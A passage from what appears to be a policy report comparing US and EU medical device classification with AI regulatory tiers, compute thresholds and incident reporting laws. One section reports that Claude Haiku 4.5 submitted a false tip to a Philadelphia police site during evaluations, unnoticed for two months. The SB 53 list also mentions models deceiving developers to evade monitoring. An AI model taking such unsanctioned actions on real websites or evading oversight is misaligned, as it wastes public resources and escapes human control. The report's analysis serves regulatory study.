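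A trial would probably not have exposed the danger of morcellators. The studies covered by Kramer and colleagues' review had 308 patients on average. If 1 in 350 women has a hidden sarcoma, a trial of that size has only a 59% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 1,050 women. Even if a cancer had returned in one patient, that would not have proved that the blades had spread it. But reviewers could have asked how often surgeons mistake a cancer for a fibroid, and hospital pathology records could have provided an estimate. The FDA needed someone to ask that question in 1991, and a higher class makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

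Tests of AI models have the same strengths and limits. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 10% of attempts, 50 attempts will almost certainly reveal the problem. A failure that happens once in a million tasks, or only after customers connect the model to new software, will probably first appear after release, whichever tier the model is in. A stricter tier helps with those failures only if its duties continue after release.

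### What recall statistics can show

Researchers have used recalls to judge whether the FDA puts devices in the right classes. Kramer and colleagues reviewed a study of 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009, in which 71% of the devices had come through 510(k) and 7% had been exempt from review. Critics of 510(k) often cite the 71% figure as evidence that the route is unsafe.

The figure means little without the number of devices that used each route. Kramer and colleagues report that about two-thirds of newly marketed devices are exempt and about 1% go through a full PMA, which leaves roughly a third for 510(k). These shares are approximate and don't cover exactly the same years as the recalls, but they allow a rough comparison.

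| Route | Share of new devices | Share of high-risk recalls | Recall share divided by device share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | About 67% | 7% | 0.1 |
| 510(k) | About 32% | 71% | 2.2 |
| PMA | About 1% | At most 22% | Up to 22 |

By this estimate, exempt devices had a tenth of their share of high-risk recalls, 510(k) devices had about twice theirs, and PMA devices may have had more than 20 times theirs. The classes seem to be in roughly the right order of risk.

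Dubin and colleagues did the comparison more carefully. They followed 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k) and 310 approved through PMA between 2008 and 2017, and allowed for how long each had been on sale. Among devices not yet recalled, a PMA device was 2.74 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall at any given time. For the most serious recalls, the ratio was 7.30, but this figure is less precise because only 16 PMA devices had such a recall.

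Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion, and one found 510(k) devices 11.5 times as likely as PMA devices to be recalled. Dubin and colleagues think some researchers counted every approved change to a PMA device as a separate device. One study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and put the chance of a high-risk recall at 0.45%. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals and put it at about 6%.

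A system that sorts devices well should have a higher recall rate in its strictest class. Suppose that, without careful review, 30 in every 100 high-risk implants would have a fault serious enough for a recall, and that premarket approval (PMA) prevents two-thirds of those faults. Ten in every 100 implants would still be recalled. If only 2 in 100 moderate-risk devices have such a fault, PMA devices will have five times the recall rate of moderate-risk devices, even though PMA has prevented 20 recalls per 100 implants.

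The same ratio would appear if PMA prevented nothing and the implants were five times as risky to begin with. Closer monitoring of PMA devices may also uncover faults that would go unnoticed in other devices. The 2.74 figure is therefore good evidence that the FDA's classes reflect risk on average, but it can't show how much the stricter review helps. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar products that took different routes, such as the two versions of the ASR. The classes can also be seriously wrong for particular types of device, such as mesh, even if they reflect risk on average.

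Differences in recall rates within a class are more useful for finding classes that were set too low. Dhawan and colleagues found that 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) had a recall, against 11.4% of other 510(k) devices. But among the plastic surgery devices, the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation devices such as plates and screws. After adjusting for time on the market, implants and fixation devices had 3.64 times the recall hazard of lasers.

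That gap is based on only six recalled implants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.57 to 8.40. This is too little evidence for moving every implant to a higher class, but it gives the FDA a reason to look at implants first. The study included no PMA devices, so it can't show whether a higher class would have made the implants safer.

Recall counts also give very unequal events the same weight. In the plastic surgery study, one recall covered two lasers whose labels lacked a danger symbol, and another covered more than four million tissue expanders from a line of textured products linked to a rare lymphoma. The FDA put the ASR recall in only its middle category, although Dubin and colleagues judge that the ASR did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was in the top category. Morcellators and Essure were never formally recalled. A study of top-category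 recalls would therefore have missed all three devices.

### How the problems came to light

The clearest warning came from joint registries. A registry records each operation and each later replacement, so its staff can calculate and compare failure rates for every model of hip implant without waiting for a surgeon to suspect one.

Injury reports can't show what share of patients had problems, because they don't include the total number of patients who received the device. This limits what can be learned from the 19,043 reports about prolapse mesh that the FDA received between 2011 and 2013. Publicity about a product also encourages people to report, and many injuries go unreported. After the morcellator cases, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and found that some had not filed legally required reports.

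Somebody also has to read the reports and connect them. The FDA had 679 reports about the Sprint Fidelis wire but did not identify the fault, partly because the reports varied in quality and were a small fraction of all those it received. Medtronic recalled the wire three months after doctors published a series of cases. Dhawan and colleagues cite research showing that nine years of reports to the FDA's database led to only 44 public safety communications about devices.

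Lawsuits usually come later but can uncover what companies know. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 100,000 lawsuits over the mesh by 2017. Documents released in a 2013 trial over the ASR hip showed that DePuy had privately estimated in 2011 that nearly 40% of the implants would fail within five years. Lawyers had less opportunity to uncover such evidence about Essure, because premarket approval (PMA) protects makers from many claims under state law. Products that had the strictest review before sale can therefore face weaker scrutiny from the courts afterwards.

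A developer that hosts its own AI model could provide better data than any of these sources, because it can count both the failures it detects and the total number of tasks. A regulator that received both numbers could calculate a failure rate, as a joint replacement registry does. This doesn't work for models with published weights, because people can run them privately.

### Incident reports under the California and New York laws

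Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that hurt nobody but could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. The state AI laws have much narrower reporting rules.

California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and defines four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
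- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last kind can include a near miss. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian approach.

| | US device law | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
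|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All three classes | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who must report | Makers, importers and hospitals | The developer | The developer |
| Events | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | 30 days for makers | 15 days | 72 hours |

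California also requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's shorter deadline will help officials respond to an emergency, but it will do little to help them discover that a tier is wrong. The FDA's long delays over mesh and hip implants had nothing to do with whether a report arrived in three days or fifteen. In both states, the deadline also runs only from when the developer knows about the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can take months to find one and still report it on time.

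Neither law requires reports about models below the compute threshold, even when a frontier developer sells them. California does encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving those models, and it accepts reports from the public, so the state could still learn of some incidents.

Reports that cover only models above the threshold can show that those models are dangerous, but not that models below it should be moved above it. The FDA could learn about problems with mesh while the device was still in Class II because the duty to report them didn't depend on premarket approval (PMA).

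The definitions also give regulators little to learn from unless a catastrophe happens. A state could receive no reports for years, either because the models were safe or because every warning sign was too minor to count. A better rule would also require reports of serious near misses and of how many times the model had done the same kind of task without trouble.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

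*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes several cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

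Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the lower of the two sets of safeguards it was then using for new models. Its larger models at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were under the stricter ASL-3. The false tip does not by itself prove that Anthropic put Haiku 4.5 in too low a tier.

The incident doesn't support that conclusion, because the tiers concern a different danger. ASL-3 adds protection against theft of a model's weights and against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose ASL-2 for Haiku 4.5 because its tests suggested only limited risks of that kind. Sending a false tip only requires filling in a web form, so it isn't evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon.

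The stricter safeguards would probably not have stopped the tip either, because a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses is not designed to block a message about a murder. In Anthropic's automated tests before release, Haiku 4.5 also showed less misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, so being in the higher tier did not mean that a model would behave better on a website.

A single event also doesn't show how often such events occur. One false tip in a hundred similar tasks would suggest a serious fault, while one in ten million would suggest a rare error. Even if the rate were high, the first response should be a control on the particular activity, such as the containment bag for morcellators. Anthropic did this when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whatever the model's tier.

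The two-month delay is more worrying than the tip, because a company that takes that long to notice a harmless action could be just as slow to notice a dangerous one. Yet the California law would not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the incident showed no greater risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 is a frontier model under that law, because Anthropic hasn't published its training compute.

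Evidence that Haiku 4.5 belonged under ASL-3 would have to concern the dangers that ASL-3 covers. If new tests showed that the model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would have good reason to move it to ASL-3, even if nobody had yet used it for that purpose.

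## Moving a device to a higher or lower class

Even when the evidence shows that a device is in the wrong class, the FDA has to follow a formal procedure to move it. For one type of device, this took 36 years from the first petition to the final decision.

### The US procedure

The FDA can start a reclassification itself, or anyone with an interest in the device can petition for one. Either way, the change must be based on "new information". The FDA's 2015 proposal *Neurological Devices; Reclassification of Electroconvulsive Therapy Devices* explains that this term covers studies that didn't exist when the agency first classified the device. It also covers a reevaluation of the old data, if medical science or the agency's legal powers have changed since.

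The information used to change a device's class must be public and must be valid scientific evidence. The FDA can't rely on trade secrets or on a pending application for premarket approval (PMA). If an application succeeds, the FDA must wait six years after approving the device before it can use the trial results. This protects a company that paid for trials from rivals that didn't, but the best evidence for lowering a class may be unusable for years as a result.

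Before making a final decision, the FDA must publish a proposed order, convene a panel of outside experts and consider public comments. The panel can meet before or after the proposal, and the FDA doesn't have to follow its advice.

In 2012, administrative orders replaced full regulations both for changing a device's class and for requiring PMA for an old Class III type. The orders described below contain no analysis of economic costs, which a major regulation would normally need. But the slowest steps remained, such as consulting a panel and answering comments.

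If the FDA requires PMA for a device type that was on sale before 1976, makers must apply within 90 days of the order or within 30 months of the type's final classification, whichever is later. Transvaginal mesh had only just entered Class III, so its makers got 30 months. Makers of a type that has been in Class III since the 1970s get 90 days. A maker that applies in time can keep selling during the review. If it doesn't apply, its product is legally "adulterated", and the government can seize it. When a device moves down to Class II, its maker must show that it meets the new special controls.

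### Electroconvulsive therapy machines

An electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) machine passes a brief current through a patient's head to cause a seizure. Psychiatrists use it mainly for severe depression that other treatments haven't helped, and its most disputed side effect is memory loss.

Experts disagreed about the machines from the start. In 1978 an FDA panel recommended Class II because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks if doctors chose their patients carefully. After public comments, the panel met again in May 1979, and several members doubted that anyone knew enough to write a performance standard. The panel then recommended Class III, and the FDA agreed.

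The American Psychiatric Association petitioned in August 1982 to move electroconvulsive therapy machines to Class II. The panel supported the petition, and in 1983 the FDA announced that it intended to lower the class for severe depression and schizophrenia. Commenters objected that the evidence for treating schizophrenia was poor. The agency later agreed, and its 1990 proposal covered only depression. It never finalized that proposal and withdrew it in 2004, along with others that had been pending for more than five years. The machines stayed on sale throughout under the exemption for old Class III types.

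The FDA tried again in 2009. In two submissions, manufacturers argued for Class II, saying that doctors could control the risks, for example by giving fewer treatments or a smaller dose of electricity. The agency also received more than 3,000 public comments. About 80% opposed a lower class, mostly because of harm that the writers attributed to the treatment, most often memory problems. In January 2011 a new panel agreed on Class III for schizophrenia and bipolar mania, but could not agree on a class for depression or catatonia, a condition in which a patient may stop moving and speaking.

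In December 2015 the FDA proposed Class II for ECT devices used to treat severe depression in adults who had not responded to other treatments or who needed help quickly. It cited more than 60 randomised trials that compared ECT with a sham procedure or with antidepressants, and concluded that the treatment worked for about three months. Some panel members had been less sure, because the confidence interval for the comparison with sham treatment included the possibility of no effect. The FDA put the risk of death at about 1 in 10,000 patients. The ability to form new memories returned to normal within three months, but some patients still lacked personal memories after six months, and there were no good data beyond that point.

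Psychiatric News' *FDA Downgrades Risk Category* (2018) reports that the American Psychiatric Association strongly advocated the change because it could give more patients access to the treatment, but in August 2016 a lawyer for five patients petitioned against the change. In The Washington Times (2016), the lawyer accused the FDA of excluding 94% of the relevant information and of never penalising makers that ignored its requests for proof of safety. The lawyer also wrote that the 2011 panel had voted to keep the machines in Class III, which was true for schizophrenia and mania but not for depression. The complaint about makers is stronger, because the FDA built its case largely on published research, so the companies could get a lower class without having to run new trials.

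FDA received more than 3,400 comments before issuing its final order, *Neurological Devices; Reclassification of Electroconvulsive Therapy Devices* (2018). The agency did not accept patients' accounts of their treatment or individual doctors' statements as valid scientific evidence, because they gave too little detail about how the machine was used and what followed. This standard was even-handed, but it favoured the supporters of reclassification, who could point to many published studies, while some of the harms that patients described had hardly been studied.

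Some commenters asked for patient registries to track memory for a year or more. The FDA pointed to a Texas registry, which recorded 17,006 treatments of 2,675 patients in one year and one death within two weeks of treatment, from a reported drug overdose. This offers limited reassurance, because at a rate of 1 death in 10,000 patients, a registry of that size would record about one death from the treatment every four years, on average. The FDA's summary also includes no figures on memory loss.

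The final order in December 2018 went further than the proposal by adding catatonia to the Class II uses and lowering the minimum age from 18 to 13. No randomised trial had tested ECT for catatonia, so the agency relied on weaker studies, including a review covering 346 patients in which 80% to 100% responded, depending on the study. It reasoned that a placebo effect was unlikely to explain such a recovery in people who could barely move or speak.

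All other uses, including schizophrenia and mania, stayed in Class III. Makers had until March 2019 to apply for PMA for those uses, or they could remove them from the label. For the Class II uses, makers had until June 2019 to show that they met the special controls. These included electrical tests, a warning about memory loss and advice to test patients' thinking before and during treatment. Labels also had to state that nobody had demonstrated long-term safety and effectiveness. Commenters asked the FDA to drop that statement and the advice on formal testing, but it kept both.

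The split limits what makers can claim, but a psychiatrist may still use a Class II machine to treat schizophrenia, because the FDA has no power over medical practice. Commenters warned that makers would therefore have no reason to pay for a PMA application. The agency replied that makers were responsible for applying before they marketed a machine for uses that required one, which doesn't really address whether they would have a reason to apply.

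A year later the FDA split another old device type in the same way. It put cranial electrotherapy stimulators in Class II for anxiety and insomnia, but required premarket approval from makers that wanted to sell them for depression.

### Automated external defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed. If a shock is needed, it delivers one or tells a bystander to press the button. AEDs were another old Class III type that makers could sell through 510(k). In January 2011, an FDA panel recommended keeping them in Class III and requiring PMA. The FDA proposed this in March 2013 and issued its final order in January 2015.

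Reliability was the main concern. ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) cites about 72,000 problem reports and more than 100 recalls between January 2005 and September 2014.

The FDA received 66 comments and a petition to put automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in a lower class. Many commenters argued that AEDs had already proved their worth, and that requiring premarket approval would raise prices, slow innovation and leave fewer devices in public places. Some blamed failures on owners who let batteries expire. Others objected to the count of reports, because most involved devices that had failed during a routine self-test rather than a rescue. One analysis found no significant increase in the rate of reports between 2007 and 2011.

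The agency accepted that many AEDs worked well, and that it couldn't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many were in use. But it also knew that, since the panel met, companies had begun more than 40 further recalls covering over two million AEDs, often because of poor control over design or purchased parts. Recalls are better evidence than a count of reports because a company usually has to identify a fault before it can correct one.

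The FDA's strongest argument was that PMA lets it examine the manufacturing process and review every later change that affects safety. Under 510(k), makers didn't have to report many of the changes that led to recalls. The agency also doesn't generally inspect a factory before clearing a device, and it can rarely refuse clearance because the factory breaks quality rules. The FDA admitted that PMA would not prevent every recall.

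Some commenters suggested a lighter remedy, adding these checks to Class II as special controls, but the FDA considered its powers under 510(k) too limited to make that work. It therefore imposed the full PMA process, partly to get inspections and control over changes. AI law could have the same problem if one tier bundles many duties, because a regulator that wants only one of them for a certain kind of model would have to impose all of them.

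One commenter proposed putting AEDs for professionals in Class II and those for the public in Class III. A paramedic can recognise a malfunction and try something else, while an untrained bystander depends entirely on the device. The FDA refused, saying that it did not have enough information to write adequate special controls for either group.

The order gave makers plenty of time to comply. The law allowed 90 days to apply for PMA, but the FDA said it would not enforce that deadline for 18 months if a company gave notice of its plans within those 90 days. Makers of batteries, electrode pads and other essential accessories had five years, so that AEDs already installed would keep working.

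According to FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, the first approval came in January 2017, and by June 2019 six makers had at least one approved model. A new company, Avive, received approval in 2022. The feared collapse in supply apparently didn't happen, although a list of approved models can't show how many other models disappeared or whether prices rose. The FDA still advises owners of an unapproved AED to keep it ready until they have a replacement, because having no defibrillator would be worse.

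### Reclassification in Europe

Under the European Union's old device rules, a national government could ask the European Commission to move a type of device out of the class set by the general rules. France and the United Kingdom did this for breast implants, and in 2003 a Commission directive raised them from Class IIb to Class III. Manufacturers had until March 2004 to have their existing implants reassessed. A second directive, in 2005, did the same for hip, knee and shoulder replacements but left out parts such as screws and plates. Replacements already on sale had to pass the stricter assessment by September 2009 or September 2010, depending on how they had first been certified. Both directives set the dates in advance, so the stricter duties could begin without a further decision by a regulator.

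The higher class did not prevent one of Europe's worst device scandals. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone until the French regulator halted sales in 2010. The implants were in Class III and had a certificate from a notified body, but the company hid the cheaper silicone from its inspectors. A stricter design review can't help much if the manufacturer doesn't follow the approved design.

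The Medical Device Regulation later raised the class of a whole category of products, medical software, much of which had been in Class I under the old rules. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

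Almost any medical decision can harm someone if it is wrong, so the rule is broad. The law firm Gleiss Lutz finds that it leaves virtually no medical software in Class I. Osborne Clarke reports that many programs ended up in a higher class than expected and needed a full check by a notified body. Software that moved up from Class I can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if its maker met certain earlier deadlines and hasn't changed it significantly.

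In December 2025, the European Commission published a proposed revision of the device rules, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* traces the proposal to a review of those rules that began in 2024. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and to avoid raising the class unnecessarily.

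Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the proposed changes modest and expects almost all medical software to remain in at least Class IIa. COCIR's *EU MDR Targeted Revision Classification Rule 11*, a position paper from the medical imaging industry, supports simplification but objects to vague terms in the proposed rule, such as "inform" and "drive", which COCIR thinks companies and regulators could interpret differently. This is a serious weakness when makers classify their own products, because two companies could put similar programs in different classes.

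The Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the revision. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Proposal for a Regulation*, an opinion from an EU advisory body, welcomes the revision. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress in March, and Gleiss Lutz still described it as a proposal in an article written after 7 May. Until a revision becomes law, the existing Rule 11 applies.

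### Exemptions, and a petition for radiology AI

The FDA can lighten the duties for a device without changing its class. Since 1997 it has been able to exempt a Class II type from 510(k) review before sale if that review isn't needed to assure safety and effectiveness. In July 2017 it exempted about 1,000 categories of Class II product, after Congress told it to look for types that no longer needed review. Their makers must still meet the general and special controls, including reporting injuries, and the agency can learn from those reports that it has exempted the wrong type.

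In January 2021, the FDA's parent department proposed, on much weaker evidence, to exempt 83 more Class II device types, including several kinds of radiology AI. It did so largely because the agency's database contained few or no reports of harm from them. The next administration withdrew the plan that April. A lack of reports does little to show that software that reads scans is safe, because a missed tumour may come to light only years later, and people may not connect it with the software.

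Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a narrower exemption that Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for medical imaging, requested in October 2025. The petition covered four types of software: software that detects possible abnormalities, helps to diagnose them, does both, or alerts doctors to urgent scans. A company that already held a clearance for one of these products could release others without a new 510(k). A clearance for urgent alerts would apply only to more products of that type, while a clearance for any of the other three types would apply to all three. The company would also have to monitor its products after sale, train users and publish performance information.

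Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out. Each added function could need its own clearance, so companies often offered fewer functions in the United States than in Europe. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a blog on medical regulation, considered the petition better grounded in law than the earlier attempt and more explicit about its safeguards.

The FDA published the petition in December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. The American College of Radiology asked its members for their views and reports that they consistently put patient safety first. The members expected most makers to act in good faith but still had concerns about a partial exemption.

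On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused the petition. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most of the comments had opposed it and gives the agency's reasons. The FDA did not accept that one clearance shows a company can develop the next product safely. A program that finds suspicious spots needs different tests from one that judges whether a known spot is cancer. Data that represent one group of patients may also be unsuitable for another.

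The FDA supported this with its own records of every submission it had cleared for one kind of radiology software over several years. Reviewers had put all of the submissions on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a similar authorised product. This is good evidence that experienced companies still submit flawed tests, but it doesn't show how many of the products would have harmed patients, since the FDA eventually cleared all of them.

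The petition also assumed that radiologists would notice when the software made mistakes. The FDA answered that a doctor often can't tell from the image whether the software is right. If the software marks a spot on a mammogram, finding out whether the spot is cancer may take a biopsy. The agency added that the petition let companies design their own plans for monitoring products after sale and gave the FDA no way to assess those plans.

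The FDA instead recommended change control plans agreed in advance. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai replied that it had never meant to reduce safeguards, and that commenters broadly agreed the gap with other countries was real. Such a plan would help a company improve a product it already sells, but it is less useful for launching a new one, which was the petition's main purpose.

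An AI developer could use the same argument as Harrison.ai and ask for lighter duties because its previous model passed every test. The FDA's records are a reason to be cautious about accepting that argument, especially if the new model can do things the old one couldn't.

### What decided speed and direction

| Decision | First formal step | Outcome | Rule in the meantime | Split by use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
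| ECT machines | Petition for Class II, 1982 | Split order, December 2018 | Sale through 510(k) | Yes |
| AEDs | Petition for Class II, 2009 | PMA required, January 2015 | Sale through 510(k) | No |
| Radiology AI | Petition for exemption, October 2025 | Refused, April 2026 | A 510(k) for each new product | No |
| EU software rule | Commission proposal, December 2025 | Still a proposal in May 2026 | Existing Rule 11 | Already varies with the decision the software supports |

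US law places the burden of proof on those who want a lower class, since a device stays in Class III if nobody knows enough to write special controls. For ECT machines and AEDs, this had little effect for decades because their makers could still use 510(k). Patients fought to keep ECT machines in Class III, even though this classification had required very little of the makers.

Harrison.ai, by contrast, needed a clearance for every new product while it waited for an answer, so delay burdened the company rather than patients who might be harmed by a bad program. The FDA could also reject its request by letter, without a panel or a proposed order. This simpler process helps explain why the answer took less than six months, and it means a regulator can keep a rule much more easily than change it.

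Disagreement among experts probably slowed the ECT decision further. The two panels met in the same week of 2011, but the AED order came four years later and the ECT order almost eight. The AED panel had given clear advice, and the FDA had to answer only 66 comments on AEDs, compared with more than 3,400 on ECT. The ECT order also had to specify which patients and illnesses belonged in each class.

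That extra work was worthwhile because the evidence differed so much between uses. With a single class, the FDA would have had to demand PMA for a depression treatment supported by dozens of trials, or accept a schizophrenia treatment that its own panel thought unproven. A split would have achieved less for AEDs, because a badly made part can fail whether a paramedic or a passer-by uses the device.

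Assigning different classes to different uses also depends on someone controlling the use. ECT machines are available only on prescription, so a trained doctor decides when to use them off-label. A developer can label a general-purpose AI model for office work, but the label won't stop a customer from asking it about viruses.

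## Writing the power to revise an AI threshold

The disputes over electroconvulsive therapy and defibrillators followed a procedure that Congress had already set, whereas legislators working on AI can still choose their own. Most AI laws and bills with a compute threshold include a way to change it, but they differ on who may change it, how quickly and in which direction.

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 an independent laboratory finds that a chatbot gives people with no training in biology substantial help in making a weapon. The developer is a start-up with $30 million in revenue. It trained the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one, and runs it on its own computers for customers in Europe and the United States. Assume that the finding is correct and that the developer does nothing. The laws and bills differ in the number of steps and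 the minimum time needed to bring this model into their upper tiers.

### Amending the European figure

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission can raise or lower the figure and add other benchmarks and indicators.

The Commission revises the threshold through a delegated act. It consults experts from the member states, normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment, and adopts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect. Once the draft is written, the process takes about four months, or less if both institutions announce early that they won't object.

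The Commission had not used this power by July 2026, when the threshold was still 10^25. Ansari calls the threshold static and contrasts it with the compute used to train leading models, which has doubled about every six months. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, more models will enter the upper tier.

Amending the figure would be a clumsy way to cover the start-up's chatbot. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to just under 5 × 10^24, which would also cover every other general-purpose model between that figure and 10^25, most of them probably harmless.

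### Designation and rebuttal

The Commission can instead designate a single model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, test results, number of users, and types of input and output, for which the annex gives biological sequences as an example.

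The Act sets no minimum time for a designation. If officials spent two weeks checking the laboratory's results and gave the start-up two weeks to respond, they could designate the chatbot in about four weeks.

The legal test may cause more trouble than the timetable. A designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. The start-up could argue that its chatbot is far behind those models at almost everything. The Commission would have to reply that one dangerous ability is enough, and the Act does not clearly settle the point. A specialised biology model such as ESM3 might not qualify at all, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A drafter who wants to cover dangerous small models should make a dangerous ability sufficient for designation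 by itself.

One advantage of designation over any compute figure is that it doesn't depend on the developer's calculations. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A regulator that finds a surprisingly capable model just below the threshold can designate it without first proving that the developer miscounted.

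After six months, a designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. This requirement is close to the "new information" the FDA needs before changing a device's class. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The right of rebuttal works in the other direction, letting the provider of a model above the threshold argue that the obligations shouldn't apply. The Act doesn't suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the argument, so a company can't delay them by filing a weak argument.

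Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well designation and rebuttal work. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but not the arguments that providers make in their notices. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, other developers and the public may never learn why. The FDA publishes its reasons when it moves a type of device to a different risk class, and the Commission could do the same with trade secrets removed.

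### California's yearly recommendations

Only the California legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53. The Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders could check whom it covers.

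These criteria are sensible, but the law also specifies what each definition should cover. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to companies with ample resources. The start-up's chatbot fits neither description, so a department that follows its instructions closely would have no reason to recommend a definition that covers the chatbot, however dangerous it is.

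*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains why California began with such light rules. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose how they manage risk. According to the report, the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

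That makes the yearly recommendations important, because they are the law's main regular opportunity to revise the threshold based on evidence. However, almost all the evidence that SB 53 generates will come from companies already above the threshold, so the department will need outside research or voluntary reports from smaller developers to find out if the threshold is too high.

In the test case, the finding arrives a month after the first recommendations. If legislators wait for the next set in January 2028 and then pass an ordinary bill, the change will normally take effect on 1 January 2029, 23 months after the finding. If they passed the bill during 2027 instead, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, 11 months after the finding. With a two-thirds vote in both houses, an urgency statute could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, perhaps within a few weeks. Each of these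 routes requires both houses to pass a bill and the governor to sign it.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them (section 3(f), July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives). At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the decision with its reasons.

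The bar on lowering thresholds conflicts with the criteria in the same section. The official must set each threshold to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must take account of better algorithms. But as algorithms improve, the compute threshold usually needs to be lower. An official who concluded that the right figure was 5 × 10^25 could not adopt it.

A one-way power has advantages. It stops an agency from extending its own authority to companies that Congress chose to leave out, so a start-up can raise money knowing that only a new law could bring it into the tier. Inflation and cheaper computing also push more companies over fixed thresholds each year, so a power to raise them will often be useful. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the official's rulemaking authority as "narrow", which suggests that the limit was deliberate.

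The drawback is that a large developer can get lighter duties by persuading the official, but a safety group cannot get stricter ones even if the official agrees with it. The biennial review covers only whether to raise the figures, so the official does not even have to publish an opinion on whether they are too high.

Any increase would also come slowly. The official must propose the change, take public comments and publish a final regulation, which can take effect no earlier than 180 days later. With 60 days for comments and 30 to finish the text, the process would last:

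60 + 30 + 180 = 270 days

If the official also waited the full two years before starting, about 1,000 days would pass between one decision and the next change. At Ansari's rate of one doubling every six months, the largest training runs would grow about 45-fold in that time:

2^(1,000 / 182.5) ≈ 45

The bill's 180-day wait is also strange because the power it applies to can only relax the rules. A company needs time to prepare if it has to write a safety framework and hire auditors, but not if it is about to lose those duties. The regulation would at least apply only to duties that arise after it takes effect, so a company couldn't use an increase in the threshold to escape a penalty for an earlier violation.

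The Act would offer no administrative route for covering the start-up's chatbot. Congress would have to pass an amendment and the president would have to sign it. The emergency power in section 8 wouldn't help. The Secretary of Commerce could use it to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model is above the compute threshold, and the chatbot is below it.

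The July bill might also have kept the states from filling the gap. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would bar them from placing new duties on AI developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk at the frontier. A court would have to decide whether that ban applied to models below the federal threshold. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill released in November doesn't override stronger state laws, which removes much of this problem. Their comparison doesn't cover the power to raise thresholds, so it is unclear whether the revision keeps the one-way rule.

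### Approval by Congress

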